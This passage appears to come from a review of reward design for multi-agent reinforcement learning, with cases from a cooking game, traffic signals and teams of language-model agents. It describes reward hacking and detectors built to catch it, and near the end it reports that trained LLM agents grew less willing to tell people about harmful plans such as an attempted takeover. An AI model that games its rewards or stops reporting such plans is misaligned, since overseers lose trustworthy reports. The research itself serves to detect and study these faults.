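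The audit covers only cooperative tasks and predates rewards written by language models. Its standard of ten runs is still demanding for newer work. Urgun met it when training the final teams, but not when searching for rewards.

### Warning signs

Some faults appear during training, before any formal comparison. Each has a quick check, and each can also have a harmless explanation.

| Symptom | Check | Harmless explanation |
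|---|---|---|
| The training reward rises while the task metric stalls | Plot both from the start of training | The agents have learned the early steps and will soon complete the task |
| One agent is idle | Remove it and see whether the score falls | It is keeping out of the way in a narrow layout |
| Agents repeat a loop | Count rewarded events per success, such as dishes picked up per delivery | A cook puts down a dish so that it can load an onion |
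| Performance collapses with new partners | Mix agents from separate training runs | There are several equally good ways to divide the work |

Software can check for some of these signs. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes six detectors. One raises an alarm when the ratio of training reward to true performance leaves its usual range, and another when the correlation between the two drops by more than 0.5. A third flags unusual sequences of actions. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, 78.4% of the alarms were correct, and the detectors caught 81.7% of the episodes with reward hacking. These were single-agent tests, so they do not show whether such detectors would flag an idle teammate or a pair of cooks who can work only with each other.

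## Choosing a method for a new domain, and why no practice is agreed

A full comparison of reward designs can take hundreds of training runs, so a designer in a new domain has to rule out most methods beforehand. The designer can do much of this by answering five questions.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the designer have a task metric they trust? | Score every candidate reward on it | First infer the objective from people's choices or comparisons |
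| Can the designer train and score many teams cheaply in simulation? | Let an algorithm or a language model search for the reward | Use a potential, a difference reward or a few hand-set terms |
| Do the agents' interests conflict? | Change the payoffs that the agents learn from | Keep the team reward and improve guidance and credit |
| Does the designer control every agent's training reward? | Set the rewards directly | Use payments, taxes or binding transfers |
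| Would a change in the game's equilibria be dangerous? | Add only potentials | Allow any reward that passes the tests |

The kitchen is an easy case because deliveries are a clear metric, training takes little compute, both cooks belong to the same designer, and a different division of labour does no harm. A search is a reasonable choice, although the designer should first try a few hand-set weights to see whether a search improves on them.

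Some answers can conflict. In the cleaning game, the agents' interests conflict, so the designer needs to create new equilibria. But a designer worried about unplanned changes would add only potential-based rewards, which preserve the original equilibria. That guarantee is useful only if the designer trusts the original game. A sensible order is to change the payoffs first, check the equilibria of the new game, and only then add potential-based rewards to speed up learning.

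### An existing guide

Bahrpeyma offers a decision guide that lists seven types of task, and the earliest takes priority if several fit. The first is multi-agent credit assignment, for which Bahrpeyma recommends combining potentials with difference rewards. The second is a task with a trusted formal specification, such as a plan, from which the designer can derive a potential. In the kitchen, the order of steps for making soup is such a specification. The five questions above don't ask about specifications, but having one is a good reason to try a potential even where searching takes little compute.

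The two approaches agree on several points. Bahrpeyma also recommends learning from people's preferences when nobody can write the objective down, and points out that potential-based shaping then has no stated task reward whose best policies it could preserve. When compute is plentiful and designing the reward is the bottleneck, the guide favours meta-gradients or language models.

No entry in the guide covers whether the agents' interests conflict or who controls their rewards. The first entry also lists preserved Nash equilibria as the guarantee available to a designer. Of the two combinations Devlin and colleagues tested, only CaP provides this guarantee. DRiP performed better, but it preserves the equilibria of the game with difference rewards, which may differ from those of the original game.

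### Why a good reward may not carry over

Any guide can offer only a starting point, because a reward that suits one learner, environment and team may fail with another. Booth and colleagues showed that this can happen when the learning algorithm changes, and Urgun's mixed battle showed that it can happen when the scenario changes.

Team size also matters, because a designer who tests only small teams might conclude wrongly that reducing noise in the reward is not worthwhile. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) tested several ways of giving credit to language-model agents. With three agents, a less noisy hybrid signal did not improve training, and all four predictions about it failed. But a shared reward gets noisier as the team grows. For one role, an estimate of what the team would lose without the agent had 0.41 times the noise of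 the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine. In nine-agent teams, agents that learned from a version of the difference reward beat otherwise identical agents that learned from the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons.

### Different aims

Researchers also have different goals when they change a reward. Those who add a potential usually want to speed up learning without changing which policies are best. Those who use difference rewards want each agent's reward to reflect its own contribution, and those who use inequity aversion want to change the game the agents play.

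The same result can therefore count as success or failure, depending on the method. If agents in the cleaning game still do not clean, an inequity penalty has failed, but a potential has worked as intended because it is not meant to change the game. Bahrpeyma names changing the game while appearing to speed up learning as the main danger for cooperative teams, whereas Hughes and colleagues changed the game on purpose.

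### Proofs and measured results

Some designers rely on a proof that a reward is safe, and others rely on the scores of the agents trained with it. Bahrpeyma's table covers 21 methods that add a changing reward to the task reward. It classifies them by what drives the changes and what each method guarantees, and one method appears twice because its guarantee depends on the setting.

| What drives the changes | Preserves the exact optimum | Weaker formal result | No proof, but selected by results | Neither |
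|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed schedule | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent's experience | 6 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Measured performance | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| The stage of the task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The six methods in the first column include potential-based difference rewards, and the five whose shaping is selected by results include LIRPG and the learned weights of *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*. None of the 21 methods both selects its shaping by measured return and preserves exact optimality. Bahrpeyma calls this an observation about the reviewed literature, not a theorem. Bahrpeyma found the methods by following citations, without a fixed database search or a second person to check the selection, so the absence of a method that does both may partly reflect which methods the review included.

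LIGS, which is not in the tally, nearly fills the gap if its learned rewards cancel as its proof requires. The tally includes ROSA, a related method from the same group, but lists only a convergence result for it.

A designer can combine the two. An algorithm could search only among potentials, keep each one fixed during a training run, and select the one that scores best on the task metric. Every candidate would then preserve the best policies. However, the search could not find useful rewards of other kinds, such as the 5-point bonus that works in the three-action game.

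If the designer wants the shaping to fade during training, the weight has to go inside the potential. With weight w when the agent leaves a state and w′ when it reaches the next one, the safe reward is

F = γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s)

Suppose a dish has a potential of 3, γ is 0.99, and the weight falls from 1 to 0.5 between picking the dish up and putting it down. If the ordinary shaping reward is multiplied by the current weight, the cook gets 2.97 for picking the dish up and loses only 1.485, after discounting, for putting it down. The cook therefore gains 1.485 for accomplishing nothing. If the weight is instead placed inside the potential, the cook gets 1.485 and loses the same amount after discounting. Bahrpeyma found no scheduled method in the tally that used this safe form.

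### Few comparisons across domains

Better comparisons could settle some of these disagreements, but the published studies are hard to combine. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of rewards made with language and vision models, gives no statistical summary because the studies differed too much in their tasks, reward scales, learning algorithms, sources of feedback and search budgets. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem with multi-agent algorithms, which researchers often test under fixed conditions that match each type's assumptions. This makes it hard to judge how well each type would work elsewhere.

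Bahrpeyma found no benchmark that combined naturally sparse rewards, prior knowledge of adjustable quality, goals that change during training, and long tasks with several parts. Bahrpeyma also did not check how many published studies meet the review's reporting standards, so nobody yet knows how much of the evidence supports changing a reward during training rather than just adding a reward.

### What automation leaves to people

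A designer who uses an algorithm to learn the reward still has to choose the outer objective, the space of rewards the algorithm may consider, and the rule for stopping.

A supporter of automation can reply that a sparse outer objective is much easier to state than a dense reward. The kitchen's designer has to say only that deliveries count, without knowing what an onion is worth. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* gives this reply some support. A reward for completing the task may be the most faithful statement of the goal, even though it is very hard for agents to find by exploration. Each added term creates another way for the reward to depart from that goal.

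The reply is convincing when success is a countable event. When goals conflict, as reducing delay and ensuring fairness do at a road junction, the outer objective also needs weights. A search keeps whichever reward scores highest, so it can select one that exploits a fault in the score.

Limiting the rewards that a language model can produce makes them easier to check but rules out some useful ones. In one system that the review describes, the model fills in the parameters of reward functions that people prepared in advance. A model that writes the whole reward program also chooses the variables and how to combine them, so the program's logic can be wrong as well as its weights. With several agents, the designer must also decide whether the program may give agents different rewards and whether it may use information that an individual agent cannot see.

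The length of each trial can determine which reward a search selects. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, heavy taxes looked good until productivity collapsed, so a search that ended each trial early could have selected them. Longer trials would reveal the collapse, but the search could then test fewer candidates on the same budget.

### Traffic signals

In traffic-signal control, a typical system has one agent at each junction to decide which traffic gets a green light. Researchers broadly agree that the lights should keep traffic moving, but the rewards they use differ widely.

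*Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) surveys earlier rewards, which use between one and six measurements. Two of the six-part rewards share queue length, waiting time, throughput and a measure of delay. One also penalises switching the lights and giving time to minor streets, while the other adds travel time and speed. Another reward counts the travellers affected by delay, including pedestrians and people on public transport.

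Recent papers are no closer to agreement. In *SelectLight* (2026), each agent loses a point for every second that a vehicle is stopped on the roads into its junction. *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026) uses

reward = −0.7 × waiting + 0.2 × speed − 0.1 × fuel

with each measurement scaled by a typical maximum. The weights are meant to reflect priorities, but the paper gives two different scales. The text divides speed by 15 metres per second and fuel by 50 millilitres, whereas the formula uses 20 and 100. The second version halves the effective weight on fuel.

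A reward may not carry over between settings, even within one paper. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) penalises queue length plus 0.2 times waiting time in one road network. If four cars have each waited 30 seconds, the queue adds 4 points to the penalty and the waiting adds 24, so waiting dominates despite its small weight. The researchers dropped the waiting term for a model of Monaco, arguing that it often makes rewards too variable when roads differ in length and capacity.

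Direct comparisons show that the obvious reward for a metric does not always give the best result on it. In *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026), agents penalised for waiting time ended with a wait of 320.1 seconds. Agents rewarded for reducing waiting time had the lowest average, 4.4 seconds, and agents penalised for queues averaged 9.3. The paper's momentum-based reward gave the shortest queues and the highest throughput, but by small margins. Its throughput was 664 vehicles, against 656 and 654 for the other two.

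The gap between the two waiting rewards may come entirely from the learning process. Suppose Wₜ is the total waiting time at step t, the plain reward is −Wₜ₊₁, and the other reward is the reduction, Wₜ − Wₜ₊₁. If the task continues indefinitely and the waiting times stay bounded, then

return from the reduction = W₀ + (1 − γ) × return from the plain reward

The starting value W₀ does not depend on the policy, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order. But an agent rewarded for the reduction can tell at once whether its last action helped, while the plain reward mostly reflects cars that were already waiting. If the paper defines its rewards this way, its result shows that a real learner can handle two equivalent objectives very differently.

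*LightSim* (2026), a traffic simulator with six built-in rewards, gave a similarly surprising result. Agents trained on "pressure", the difference between traffic density before and after the junction, scored better on queues (−16,762) than agents trained on queues directly (−25,099). Agents trained on throughput scored −41,435.

*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) describes a pressure reward that penalises the total queue entering a junction minus the total queue leaving it. If the penalty uses the signed difference, not its absolute value, a light earns 1 point for moving a car onto a clear road but 2 for moving it into another queue. A light could therefore increase its reward by passing congestion to the next junction.

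The five questions give traffic a fairly clear starting point:

- **Metric.** The transport authority has to choose one. Total stopped time treats one car stuck for an hour the same as 60 cars stopped for a minute each, so the authority may also want a limit on the longest wait.
- **Simulation.** Training is cheap enough to search over weights. The search could include queues, pressure and reductions in waiting time.
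- **Interests and control.** One authority usually owns all the lights, so it does not need to pay them. Rewards for each junction can still conflict, which favours selecting them by results for the whole network.
- **Danger.** A poor equilibrium could leave a side street waiting indefinitely. The designer should test for this before using the policy on real roads.

The designer can also find out which reward terms matter by removing them and retraining. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) trains separate agents with the full reward, without the waiting term, without the queue term, and without either, then scores them all on average delay and queue length.

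A simulated reward may still give the wrong weight to what matters on the road. *Sim2Signal* (2026) trains short probe policies, each on a single measurement, and records their scores in the target environment. Suppose one policy produces an average queue of 10 cars and a wait of 40 seconds, another produces 14 cars and 20 seconds, and both score −18. The only weights that fit both scores are −1 per car and −0.2 per second. With more policies and noisy scores, the designer estimates the weights by regression, then retrains the agents in simulation with those weights. If the real score also depends on something the simulation leaves out, such as pedestrians' waiting time, the inferred weights may be wrong.

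*Sim2Signal* also tests a search that proposes reward weights, briefly trains a policy with them in simulation, and scores that policy in the target environment. Both methods need a person to define the real score first.

### Teams of language models

For teams of language models, researchers disagree even about whether each agent needs its own reward. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play a chief executive and up to eight specialists, who divide work and exchange messages. Their method computes a single learning signal from the team's total reward and applies it to everything the agents write, without estimating individual contributions. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. After training, teams with eight specialists beat the same model working alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and their average score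 across all 16 was 3.6 points higher.

These results show that a shared signal can be enough, but not that individual credit would be worse. Much of the benefit of teams came from producing more text. A single agent with the same token budget recovered about four fifths of the improvement, though it took about three times as long.

Even this simple design has hand-set additions. Zarov and colleagues penalise malformed tool calls, calls that produce errors, and teams that hire fewer specialists than their budget allows. The hiring penalty forces the model to practise teamwork, but it also discourages working alone on tasks where that would be better.

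Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 takes a different approach. As Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, explains, its orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, learns from

reward = task result + λ₁ × parallel work + λ₂ × finished subtasks

The second bonus discourages the orchestrator from starting useless agents just to collect the first. The weights on both bonuses fall to zero during training. According to Zarov and colleagues, Kimi's developers trained only the orchestrator and froze the other agents because training was unstable and it was unclear how to divide credit among the agents.

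Other designs give each agent more specific feedback. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) adds a reward for each role to a weighted team reward. For a coder and a tester, the team reward is the share of unit tests that the finished program passes. *UnityMAS-O* (2026) lets a designer define a reward for each role from a single output, a turn or the whole run, rather than imposing a common reward. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) has separate rewards for sharing information, requesting it and giving correct private answers, and credits the relevant part of each message.

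*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) uses a reward with nine terms for gathering information from the web. They include terms for matching the correct answer, useful communication, informed searching and agreement between agents. The design also allows for penalties for wrong or premature answers, but these were set to zero in the reported runs.

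People usually set reward weights by hand. Zhang reviewed 84 works collected up to May 2026 and found that every reward combining several types of signal had hand-tuned weights. Some designers also change the weights by hand during training. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) weights coordination more heavily early on, to stop agents from sending needless messages, and quality more heavily later. Removing the coordination term slowed learning.

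Zhang notes that methods with many reward terms tend to report smaller gains over their own baselines than methods with few. More terms give agents more to exploit, for example by padding messages or making unnecessary tool calls. But Zhang treats this only as a hypothesis, because the studies are too different to compare directly.

The answers to the five questions differ from those for traffic, mainly because training takes so much computation. Each of *Avalon-M1*'s training steps used between 200 and 900 groups of 16 attempts, and the time limit for an attempt rose from two hours to just over five. Few developers could repeat such a training run 30 times to search for a reward. This favours a shared reward with a few hand-set terms, or a credit method such as COSAC that needs no extra calls to the real reward. Any comparisons a developer can run should use teams of the intended size.

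The metric is more trustworthy for some tasks than for others. Software can check a program against tests, but Zarov and colleagues used another language model to grade work against written criteria. They also had problems with nearly all the publicly available training environments, including reward hacking, incomplete instructions and missing solutions. These faults need to be fixed before the choice of credit method matters.

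Zhang offers a separate decision tree for choosing that method, based on whether the number of agents changes, the orchestrator is the bottleneck, runs are long, and agents have different roles or debate one another. The tree is useful once the developer has a sound team reward, but it does not help the developer find one.

When one developer trains the whole team, the agents have no built-in conflict of interest and the developer controls their rewards.

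Zarov and colleagues tested for dangerous changes in behaviour by checking whether agents would take part in harmful plans and whether they would report the plans to people. Agents almost always refused to take part at every stage of training. But reporting fell persistently in two of the three scenarios, an attempted takeover and a cyberattack. In the third, which involved a falsified safety report, reporting fell and then recovered.

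The researchers suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, although their experiments did not isolate the cause. They plan to try rewarding reports. Rewarding every report could encourage false alarms, so someone would also have to judge which reports were justified.
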